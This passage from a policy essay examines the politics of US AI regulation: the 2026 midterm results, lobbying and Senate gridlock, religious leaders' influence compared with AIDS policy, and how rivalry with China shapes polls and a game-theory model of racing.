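The industry gained few visible victories from its spending. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). By Gage's count, all 11 candidates whom two AI populist groups targeted also lost. But Democrats did extremely well almost everywhere, including South Carolina, so some of these candidates would probably have lost anyway.

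Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought, because people voted on the issue itself. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures on data centres. But these votes were about electricity, water and land, and someone who opposes a nearby data centre may have no opinion about testing frontier models.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races unsettled.

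Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victories. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim, writing in Transformer, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll does not refute this, since voters who called AI a major factor might have chosen the same party without it.

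WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on investigations, calls AI a newly prominent issue and notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It does not estimate AI's effect on the vote.

Hashim focuses on legislation and expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower limits on state laws. WilmerHale also expects more legislation, but emphasizes hearings, document requests and subpoenas about matters such as chip exports, military uses of AI and how companies test their models.

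WilmerHale's forecast about investigations depends on fewer conditions, because a majority can investigate without 60 votes in the Senate or the president's agreement. Companies could still resist, and Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) warns that enforcing subpoenas is difficult.

Hashim's forecast depends on Republican votes. To end debate, Democrats would need four Republican senators if they held 56 seats, or five if they held 55. Hashim thinks getting four should be easy because the defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump. Overriding a veto would be much harder. By WilmerHale's count, it would take 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for the bill.

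So a strong law probably requires Trump's signature. Hashim argues that Trump might sign one, because the defeat could discredit the advisers who opposed regulation and because AI companies are likely to soften their opposition. This is plausible but speculative, and in September Trump was still arguing against a slowdown.

### Congress and the White House in December 2026

Republicans control Congress until 3 January 2027, and they have little time left for AI. They must fund the government by 11 December and also deal with the annual defence bill, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026).

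Democrats are deciding how to use their majority. Van Hollen is challenging Schumer for Senate majority leader, and AI has become an issue in the contest. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen wants to pass bipartisan AI bills, create a joint committee of both parties and give existing committees a larger role in oversight. Hickenlooper prefers a special Senate committee. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had proposed one in September.

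A new committee could take lasting responsibility for AI in Congress, where several committees now share the subject. It could also delay legislation, because the Senate would first have to create the committee and choose its members. Existing committees could start in January with the bills from 2026.

Investigations will probably come first. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). These investigations might build support for new rules, but they might also make Trump less willing to sign a Democratic bill.

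Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the December 2025 order remains White House policy on state laws and that Trump still has the veto. Congress has not passed a broad federal law on frontier AI.

### Other explanations for the delay

Voters' party identities explain this delay poorly. Most Republican voters want more AI regulation, and the Senate's clearest vote on AI was 99 to 1. If party identity were the main cause, we would expect most Republican voters to oppose regulation and Congress to divide by party. The Senate result is only one vote, however, and party leaders usually avoid votes that would expose their members, so the voting record may not show all of the conflict.

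Ordinary gridlock better explains why Congress has passed so little AI law. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the journalist Casey Newton's point that years of argument about social media after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress and left the subject mainly to judges and juries. Democratic Illinois and Republican Texas both passed AI laws, although their legislators faced many of the same companies and the same scientific uncertainty as Congress. Unlike Congress, each state's government was controlled by one party that did not need to find 60 votes in a Senate of 100.

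The two parties can still agree on some legislation despite gridlock. On 1 December, soon after a bitter election, the House gave final approval to a compromise on energy permits that the Senate had already passed, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026). So the 60-vote rule makes agreement on AI harder but not impossible, and something about the AI bills themselves must also contribute to the gridlock.

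Lobbying is a plausible influence on federal AI law. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $1 million. These totals cover many subjects besides AI safety, and the companies do not all want the same thing, so the totals do not measure opposition to regulation.

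Many companies want Congress to pass a law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws, but they failed to get one in 2025. Their lobbying may have slowed legislation mainly by tying federal safety rules to preemption, which gave Democrats and some Republicans a reason to vote no.

Lobbying and Senate procedure can together block a bill that has support from both parties. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Van Hollen's plan mentions, would have restricted how the largest technology platforms favour their own products. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 to 6 in January 2022, with votes from both parties. The companies campaigned hard against it, and Schumer, who controlled the schedule as majority leader, never brought it to a vote of the full Senate.

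Technical uncertainty seems to matter less for the mildest rules, such as audits and incident reports. These are ways to learn about a danger that nobody fully understands, and three very different groups of drafters could require them without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Uncertainty is a bigger obstacle to blocking a model, because legislators have to decide how much evidence the government needs. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which may be very hard to do.

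Rivalry between politicians probably adds to the delay, though divisions among voters explain little of it. The new Congress should provide a better test. If Republicans who supported the FRONTIER Act in 2026 vote against a similar bill once Democrats control the agenda, the most likely reason would be reluctance to give the other party a success. If they support it and it still fails, the cause is more likely to be the veto, the companies' opposition or the concessions needed to override state laws.

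## Religious authority in AIDS policy and AI policy

Voters take cues from religious leaders as well as from politicians. During the AIDS epidemic, conservative American Christians first helped delay their government's response and later helped create one of the largest health programmes in history. Jesse Helms, a Baptist and Republican senator from North Carolina, took part in both.

### Stigma and the early American response

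The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) described the first known cases of AIDS in June 1981, in five gay men in Los Angeles. By March 1983, federal agencies knew enough to publish advice on avoiding infection, but they did not send advice to every household until May 1988. Britain also had a conservative government and far fewer cases, yet it delivered a leaflet to every home in January 1987.

Many American Christians saw AIDS as a consequence of sin. The preacher Jerry Falwell, whose organization Moral Majority had helped mobilize voters for Ronald Reagan, called the disease God's punishment. Pat Buchanan, a Catholic columnist, wrote in 1983 that nature was taking revenge on gay men, and became Reagan's communications director two years later. Reagan gave no major speech on the epidemic until 31 May 1987, by which time more than 20,000 Americans had died.

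Reagan also wanted to cut domestic spending in general, which could explain why his administration repeatedly requested less money for AIDS than Congress provided. That goal cannot explain the administration's silence about AIDS, because speeches cost almost nothing. Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, the government's chief spokesman on health, later wrote that officials had kept him out of discussions of AIDS for more than five years.

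Koop was an evangelical Christian and a prominent opponent of abortion. When Reagan finally asked him for a report on AIDS, Koop recommended condoms and early sex education, which dismayed many conservatives who had supported his appointment. Conservative faith therefore did not lead to a single policy. Koop believed a doctor's duty was to save lives, even if he disapproved of how patients had caught the disease.

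In October 1987, Helms showed senators a sexually explicit comic about safer sex, produced by an AIDS charity in New York. The charity had paid for the comic with private money but also received federal grants. Helms proposed to ban federal funding for AIDS education that would "promote or encourage, directly or indirectly," homosexual activity. The Senate approved the ban by 94 to 2.

Democrats controlled the Senate at the time, so this was not a party dispute. A senator who thought explicit leaflets would save lives still had to consider how a vote for them would look in a campaign ad. The Helms amendment made it risky for health workers to use federal money for frank advice to the men most likely to catch HIV. Congress softened the wording in 1988, and a federal court struck down related CDC rules on offensive material in 1992. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many infections the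 restrictions caused.

Congress was more generous when it had a blameless patient in mind. Ryan White, a teenager in Indiana, caught HIV from a blood product for his haemophilia, and his school tried to keep him out. He died in April 1990. Four months later, a law named after him created a large care programme for people with HIV, many of them gay men. The Senate had passed it 95 to 4, with Helms voting against. By then AIDS activists were much better organized and city hospitals were overwhelmed, so sympathy for White only partly explains the law's passage.

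### How evangelical leaders helped create PEPFAR

In February 2002, the evangelist Franklin Graham held a conference in Washington on the churches' response to AIDS. Helms told the audience that he was ashamed of having done so little. A month later, he asked Congress for $500 million to stop mothers in poor countries from passing HIV to their babies.

Graham and other evangelical leaders had begun to describe AIDS as a test of Christian compassion. They compared people with HIV to the lepers Jesus healed and to the wounded traveller in the parable of the Good Samaritan. President George W. Bush, himself an evangelical, used the same parable in April 2003 to argue for PEPFAR, his programme against AIDS abroad. This frame presented African mothers, babies and orphans as the victims and treatment as the natural remedy.

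Bush proposed PEPFAR in January 2003 and asked for $15 billion over five years. The House approved it by 375 to 41, and Bush signed it in May. The money paid for antiretroviral drugs, HIV tests, prevention and the care of orphans, mostly in Africa. Nattrass compared countries and found that PEPFAR's focus countries went on to treat a larger share of their patients.

Religion was not the only reason for the programme. According to Nattrass, donors at first acted out of fear that AIDS would undermine development and threaten global security. Activists and cheap generic drugs then overturned the view that treatment was impossible in poor countries. These factors explain why rich countries in general gave more. The influence of religious leaders better explains why a conservative Republican president proposed such a large programme and why so few members of his party objected.

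Religious conservatives also shaped the conditions on the money. Congress recommended spending 20% of it on prevention and, from 2006, required that at least a third of that share, or about 7% of the total, go to programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. Religious groups could receive grants without handing out condoms. Organizations also had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, which made some reluctant to work with sex workers. The Supreme Court ended that requirement for American organizations in 2013.

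The abstinence money seems to have achieved little. In a 2016 study of 22 African countries, Nathan Lo, Anita Lowe and Eran Bendavid found no association between this funding and less risky sexual behaviour. But without the conditions, some religious conservatives might have opposed the whole programme, including the drugs.

PEPFAR lost some of this protection in 2023, when anti-abortion groups claimed that some of the organizations it funded promoted abortion. PEPFAR's defenders denied this, but Congress extended the programme for only one year instead of the usual five. The dispute was over whether the programme violated religious doctrine, not whether the patients were to blame.

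### Uganda's churches and mosques

President Museveni's government began a national AIDS programme soon after he took power in 1986 and enlisted religious leaders early. Churches ran many of the country's hospitals, and bishops have chaired the national AIDS commission. From 1992, the Islamic Medical Association of Uganda trained imams and volunteers to visit families and teach them about HIV. Some Muslim leaders objected to condoms, so the association first taught abstinence and fidelity, and added condoms after further discussion.

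The share of Ugandan adults living with HIV fell from about 15% in the early 1990s to about 5% in 2001. American conservatives credited the decline to abstinence and fidelity, and used Uganda to justify PEPFAR's spending rules.

Prevalence can fall even if nobody changes their behaviour, because it also depends on how many infected people die. Suppose 150 of 1,000 adults have HIV. In one year, 15 of them die, five other adults become infected and 15 uninfected teenagers reach adulthood. There are still 1,000 adults, but only 140 have HIV, so prevalence has fallen from 15% to 14%.

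Rand Stoneburner and Daniel Low-Beer argued in *Science* in 2004 that Ugandans had changed their behaviour, with casual sex falling by about 60%. A year later, Maria Wawer and colleagues reported that in Rakai, a southern district, deaths explained most of the decline in HIV prevalence between 1994 and 2003, and that condoms had helped limit new infections. They could both be right, since Stoneburner and Low-Beer were mainly explaining an earlier period. Neither study isolates the effect of churches and mosques, so the evidence from Uganda is stronger for the claim that religious leaders can help a government act early than for the claim that their message caused the decline.

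The churches' help had limits. When the government enlisted them, Ugandans already saw HIV mainly as a danger to ordinary families. Many of these churches later supported harsh laws against homosexuality, including a 2023 law that made gay men more afraid to visit HIV clinics.

### What separates the cases

Three conditions seem to affect whether religious leaders speed up a policy or slow it down.

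| Case | Whom people pictured as the victims | Could leaders reach across political lines? | Did the remedy offend doctrine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helms amendment, 1987 | Gay men, whom many blamed | Yes, but to support a restriction | Yes, explicit advice on gay sex |
| Ryan White law, 1990 | A sick boy, though many patients were gay men | Largely | No, mostly medical care |
| PEPFAR, 2003 | African mothers and children | Yes | Not after Congress added conditions |
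| Uganda, from 1986 | Ordinary families | Parties could barely compete, but leaders of several faiths took part | Partly, until leaders compromised on condoms |

The first row shows why reaching both parties does not by itself speed up a policy, since the parties can also agree on a restriction. The conditions are a hypothesis rather than a finding, because there are so few cases and all were chosen after the outcome was known. The conditions also tend to occur together, since people who blame the victims of a disease are more likely to find the remedy offensive.

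AI should be a relatively easy case under these conditions. Nobody blames a child for what a chatbot tells her, and few religious doctrines forbid testing software. It is less clear whether religious leaders can persuade people in both parties.

### Pope Leo XIV on AI

Leo XIV, the first American pope, took up AI as soon as he was in office. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Leo spoke in May 2025 of defending "human dignity, justice and labor" in a new industrial revolution. That November, in a message to a forum of AI developers, he told them to make moral judgment part of their work.

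Pope Leo's main statement is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical (a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching) of more than 42,000 words. He released it on 25 May 2026. Richards (2026) notes in *Pope Leo's Message in Magnifica Humanitas* that Leo had signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour.

Leo writes that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral" either, because it reflects the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. He asks lawmakers for "adequate regulatory tools" (Flores, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). He also rules out letting AI make lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions. In August he told Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily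 life*).

Leo is specific about some remedies, such as age limits on online platforms, but takes no side on whether federal law should override state AI laws. America Magazine, a Jesuit publication, quotes Father Chris Kellerman, who handles policy for the Jesuits in the United States and Canada, on the need to avoid both technical prescriptions and principles too vague to use. Leaving out preemption may help Leo keep support in both parties, but it also lets legislators cite him on either side of the main dispute in Congress.

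Politicians of both parties welcomed the encyclical. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Roundup*, reports that Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic Republican, endorsed Leo's concerns about warfare, saying that humans must make life-and-death decisions. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, praised Leo's call to protect minors. Each chose a part that fitted their existing views, and Vance's endorsement did not extend to new rules for AI companies.

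Others objected to the call for regulation. McLellan (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, agreed that AI must serve human dignity but warned that governments could use power over AI to censor and control people. He could therefore accept the Pope's principle and still reject regulation, which is a milder reaction than solution aversion.

The Church's record of governance failures may also weaken its authority. In *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, Hurley (2026) considers it fair to ask whether such an institution should advise anyone on regulation, but argues that Leo's text shows he understands those failures.

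### Other religious bodies

Evangelical leaders had addressed AI a year before the encyclical. In May 2025, the ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting powerful tools that cure diseases but opposing "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed. Christianity Daily's *Evangelical Leaders Urge Trump to Form Council on AI’s Ethical Challenges* describes their appeal for government guidance on the technology. Moore and Rodriguez had advised Trump before, so they were well placed to reach Republicans who might ignore a secular safety group.

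Most of the other statements came from coalitions:

- In June 2025, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025) asked congressional leaders to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Its members included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, an imam at Duke University and the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government.
- In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders met in Rome and signed a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Its principles were accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity, and some of the signatories met other faith leaders in Athens the following May (TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026)).
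- In November 2025, 43 faith leaders, including Jewish ones, opposed adding preemption to the annual defence bill.
- In April 2026, faith leaders asked the congressional armed services committees to limit AI weapons. They objected that the Defense Secretary could change the existing policy on human judgment at any time without asking Congress (Axios (2026)).

These coalitions represent fewer people than their titles suggest. The imam signed as an individual scholar, and Mormon Women for Ethical Government is independent of the Latter-day Saint church. Several people signed more than one letter, and the Word & Wisdom Coalition (2025) reused whole passages from the June letter in November. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a secular organization that lobbies for AI rules, publicized the November letter on its website (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*). The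 letters are therefore not fully independent evidence of religious demand for regulation, though this does not make the signatories insincere.

The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* gives the fairly practical reason that both federal and state governments have a role in protecting citizens from abuse. The US Catholic bishops sent Congress their own policy recommendations in 2025, according to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*.

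Some religious statements on AI address matters other than law. Southern Baptist leaders, for example, issued one in June 2026 to guide pastors in using AI in their ministry (Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings*). Other religious leaders met representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI in New York in spring 2026 to discuss the ethics of the technology (Fauria (2026), in *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*). An Anthropic executive, Christopher Olah, also supported the release of the encyclical at the Vatican. Talks with companies could change how a chatbot behaves sooner than Congress could, but a company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive.

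### Religious arguments for developing AI

A Christian who believes in a duty to heal the sick can want AI to advance quickly without contradiction. Moore and Rodriguez argued for that position while opposing machines that nobody can control. The Logos & Sofia coalition took a similar view, comparing AI to fire, language and law as tools that people should use wisely rather than fear or worship.

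Peter Thiel, a technology investor and a Christian, goes much further. In lectures in 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist, the deceiver of Christian prophecy, could come to power by promising safety from dangers such as AI. On this view, a world government strong enough to stop AI would be worse than the risk itself. Thiel later called Pope Leo a "Chinese communist agent" for wanting regulation.

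Under Thiel's argument, regulating AI would violate religious doctrine. Objections of this kind did much to limit AIDS education, but his argument has no comparable following in the churches so far. If it spread among conservative Christians, Republicans who dislike regulation would also have a religious reason to oppose it, and compromise could become harder.

Other conservatives have found common ground with the encyclical. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* links Leo's rejection of transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, to growing scepticism of Silicon Valley. It also compares his concern for children with Republican proposals in Congress.

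### The Institute for Family Studies surveys

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative think tank that promotes marriage and family life, tested some of these messages on voters. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans that combined a national sample with larger samples in Michigan and five strongly Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah).

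Voters read statements by five public figures in random order and without their names.

| Speaker | What the statement said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment" and design systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and serves a rich elite | 44% |
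| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up scientific progress and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The United States must help its companies win by cutting red tape and building infrastructure | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is "a moral obligation" | 32% |

Net agreement, the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed, was 20 points for Altman's statement (38 − 18), 14 for Sacks's (35 − 21) and 1 for Andreessen's (32 − 31). Hawley's and the Pope's statements both scored higher than Altman's, so fewer than 24% of voters must have disagreed with Hawley's.

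Respondents didn't see the names, so the survey tested the messages and not the Pope's authority. Some statements were also easier to agree with than others. A person who opposes every AI regulation could agree that developers should have good morals, while agreeing with Hawley means accepting that AI harms workers. The Pope's 28-point lead over Andreessen may therefore mostly reflect milder wording. To measure papal authority, researchers would have to show the same statement with and without Leo's name, much as Afrouzi and colleagues compared presidents with an actor.

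IFS opposes preemption and had warned against it before the survey. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and note that some respondents complained of a pro-AI bias. A few complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people with strong views often see neutral questions as biased. The report also does not name the polling company or give the interview dates.

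The survey's candidate experiment is more informative because it varied positions at random. Each voter heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one position on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, even among Republican voters, but not in other states. Making companies liable for harm to children was popular with both parties' voters. Toscano and Stone warn against taking these answers literally, because voters weigh many positions on election day.

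Even among the families IFS wants to represent, more parents worried about jobs than about religion. Among parents registered to vote, 38% worried about what AI would mean for their children's job prospects, while 26% worried about passing on their religious practice.

### What religious Americans think about AI

Many churchgoers are uneasy about AI, but pollsters have mostly asked them about its effect on their faith. In a survey by Lifeway Research, a Southern Baptist research organization, 61% of Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the others (Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity*).

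That 12-point difference is probably not due to chance. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a sample of 1,200 and a margin of error of 3.2 points. The three percentages imply that about half the sample held evangelical beliefs, which makes the margin for the gap roughly 6 points. But everyone in the sample went to church at least monthly, so the survey cannot show whether religious people worry more than others. Also, someone who fears that chatbots will write sermons may have no view on testing frontier models.

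Many practising Christians worried about AI replacing God, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. Yet a November 2025 survey of 1,514 American adults by the Barna Group, a Christian research firm, found that 48% of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually (Christianity Daily's *Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth*).

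Religious leaders may find it harder to persuade Democrats than Republicans. In an April 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,592 adults, 75% of Republicans but only 38% of Democrats saw religion's influence as positive (Christianity Daily's *Pew Survey Finds Most Americans View Religion as a Positive Force*). However, most Democrats already want more AI regulation, so persuading them may matter less. Religious leaders would add most by persuading Republicans, whose support for regulation is weaker and who trust religion more.

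### Have religious leaders changed AI law?

Nobody has yet traced an American AI law to a religious statement. Soon after the encyclical came out, Elham Tabassi, who directs the Brookings Institution's work on AI, said she did not expect it to drive "any sort of legislation", though it might influence the wider conversation.

The timing of the June 2025 letter against the moratorium most suggests influence, since the Senate removed the moratorium eight days later. But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also objected, and Republican populists in the Senate had their own reasons to oppose it. Republican leaders dropped preemption from the defence bill after the November letter, but many other groups were also lobbying against preemption at the time. In both cases the outcome would probably have been the same without the faith leaders.

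Catholic policy experts told Flores that the encyclical was shaping discussions in Congress and state legislatures. There is evidence of contact with Congress. Kellerman sent congressional leaders a summary of the Pope's proposals on 2 June 2026, and three theologians spoke at a briefing in the Capitol on 17 June, according to Boston College's *Congressional briefing on 'Magnifica Humanitas'*. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, met Leo that summer and then wrote to the heads of eight technology companies to ask how they would align their products with the encyclical, though his letter does not oblige the companies to do anything.

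Some of the laws and bills that people mention alongside the encyclical predate it. Hawley and the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner introduced their bill on AI and job losses in November 2025. The Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes, became law in May 2025.

It may be too early to expect a result from the encyclical, which was only six months old in early December 2026. Fifteen months passed between Graham's AIDS conference and the signing of PEPFAR, even with a sympathetic president in office. PEPFAR also had the help of Helms, a powerful opponent who publicly changed his mind and then asked for money. No senator has yet done the same on AI and given religion as the reason.

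## National rivalry as a reason to regulate AI less or more

Pope Leo can appeal to people in every country, but national governments write most AI rules, and voters may judge those rules by how they affect their own country's position. National identity can therefore divide countries much as ethnic boundaries divide groups within a country. If people see a shared danger as a contest between countries, they see caution as a concession to the other side. The same rivalry can also be a reason for strict controls, especially when the burden falls mostly on foreigners.

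### The "Chinese virus" and closed borders

In the SSRC essay, Lieberman observed that many leaders first responded to COVID-19 by emphasizing national borders, even within Europe. Trump, for example, called it the "Chinese virus" and tried to curb immigration. Lieberman accepted that travel limits can slow an epidemic, but worried that talk of a foreign disease would mislead people about who could catch it.

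There is some evidence that the label "Chinese virus" increased prejudice. Yulin Hswen and colleagues studied nearly 1.3 million hashtags from the week before and the week after Trump first tweeted the phrase in March 2020. About half of those used with #chinesevirus expressed anti-Asian sentiment, compared with a fifth of those used with #covid19. But people who already disliked Asians were probably more likely to choose #chinesevirus. Lindsay Dhanani and Berkeley Franz avoided this problem by running an experiment that randomly varied how a text described the virus. Participants whose text stressed the connection with China expressed more negative attitudes towards Asian Americans than those who read a neutral text. Neither study shows that the label delayed public health measures.

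The focus on borders did lead to one fast measure. On 31 January 2020, Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from entering the US, about six weeks before most states closed their schools. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* that even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would do little to change the epidemic's course unless countries also reduced transmission at home. Genetic evidence also suggests that New York's first large outbreak came mainly from Europe, and Trump did not restrict travel from there until mid-March.

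Australia and New Zealand shut out most foreigners in March 2020, imposed strict rules at home as well, and had very few Covid deaths that year. Closing borders was not a mistake in itself, but a government risks treating it as a substitute for domestic measures, which are harder to impose because they restrict its own voters.

### What Americans say when a poll mentions China

People usually cite national rivalry to argue for fewer domestic rules on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Whether voters agree depends heavily on how pollsters describe the choice.

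A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026 asked about both the danger of AI and national competition over it. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's summary that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many of them were not predicting that outcome. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

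In a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it for its benefits, 48% of respondents preferred a pause and 31% preferred to continue. But the same respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. The mention of falling behind probably reduced support for caution, though the questions may have differed in other ways.

The polling company Change Research described the tradeoff just as explicitly and found more support for caution. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them.

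| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate AI regulation with other countries, or act independently | 51% to 49% |
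| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue because of the benefits | 48% to 31% for a pause |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slow down and potentially fall behind, or not | Split |

The December question mentioned China and still drew the largest majority for caution. It gave no downside to caution, whereas the Politico question raised the risk of falling behind. Change Research also included a downside, but it asked about rules, and voters may think companies can obey strict rules without slowing down much. The dates matter too, because by September Trump was openly arguing against a slowdown.

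The May question, which divided Democrats and Republicans, did not mention China, so a Republican who wanted to act alone could have been thinking of the European Union or the United Nations. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, gives a margin of error of 3 points for the 1,002 voters, so the overall result was a tie.

The parties seem to differ more about the importance of leading in AI than about its dangers. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that in June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, a gap twice as large. The comparison is rough because one poll grouped people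 by vote and the other by party.

People can fear losing a lead in AI only if they think their country has one, and just 12% of Americans in the Pew survey thought the United States was ahead of China. Another 36% thought China was ahead, and 33% were unsure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%), but less likely to consider American leadership important. The party gap on the importance of leadership therefore can't simply reflect different beliefs about which country is ahead.

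Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority of voters wanted to maintain the American lead in AI and slow China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Both majorities held across party lines. The two goals conflict only if the rules would end the American lead, and many voters may doubt that they would.

An earlier randomized experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group then read an argument for staying ahead, another read about the dangers of a race, a third read about humanity's common interests, and a control group read nothing more. The researchers asked everyone whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should cooperate with China even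 if that meant giving up some advantages. Many people agreed with both, and only the group that had read about the dangers clearly preferred cooperation.

That experiment concerned military spending, so it does not measure how much the China argument reduces support for domestic safety rules. A direct test would ask everyone about the same rule and add "even if China takes the lead" for a random half. With 1,000 people in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in support of about 6 percentage points.

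### Is falling behind a danger in itself?

People can make the China argument on security grounds, without appealing to national pride. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that runs banks and hospitals. If an American company builds it first, the company can restrict access while others repair the flaws, as developers did in spring 2026, but a hostile government that builds it first might use the flaws for attacks. A safety rule that delays only American developers could therefore make everyone in the United States less safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

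A lead can also give a country time for safety tests, as long as the lead is longer than the tests take. For example, a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on tests and still finish first.

Supporters of regulation reply that some dangers don't depend on which country builds the system. If nobody can control a model, an American model could harm Americans as badly as a Chinese one. Both governments would then benefit from limits that neither would accept alone.

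A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a country values being first to build very advanced AI safely at 100, a rival doing so at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. A careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both countries are careful or both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it always finishes first. The table shows the average result for one country, depending on how risky racing is.

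| What the two countries do | Racing carries a 20% risk | Racing carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Both race | 56 | 35 |
| This country races alone | 80 | 50 |
| Only the rival races | 32 | 20 |

When racing carries a 20% risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. Promises are not enough here, because each side gains by breaking them. At a 50% risk, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too (66.5 against 50), and would race only if it expected the rival to race. In this example, being careful becomes the better response to a careful rival once the risk exceeds 33.5%.

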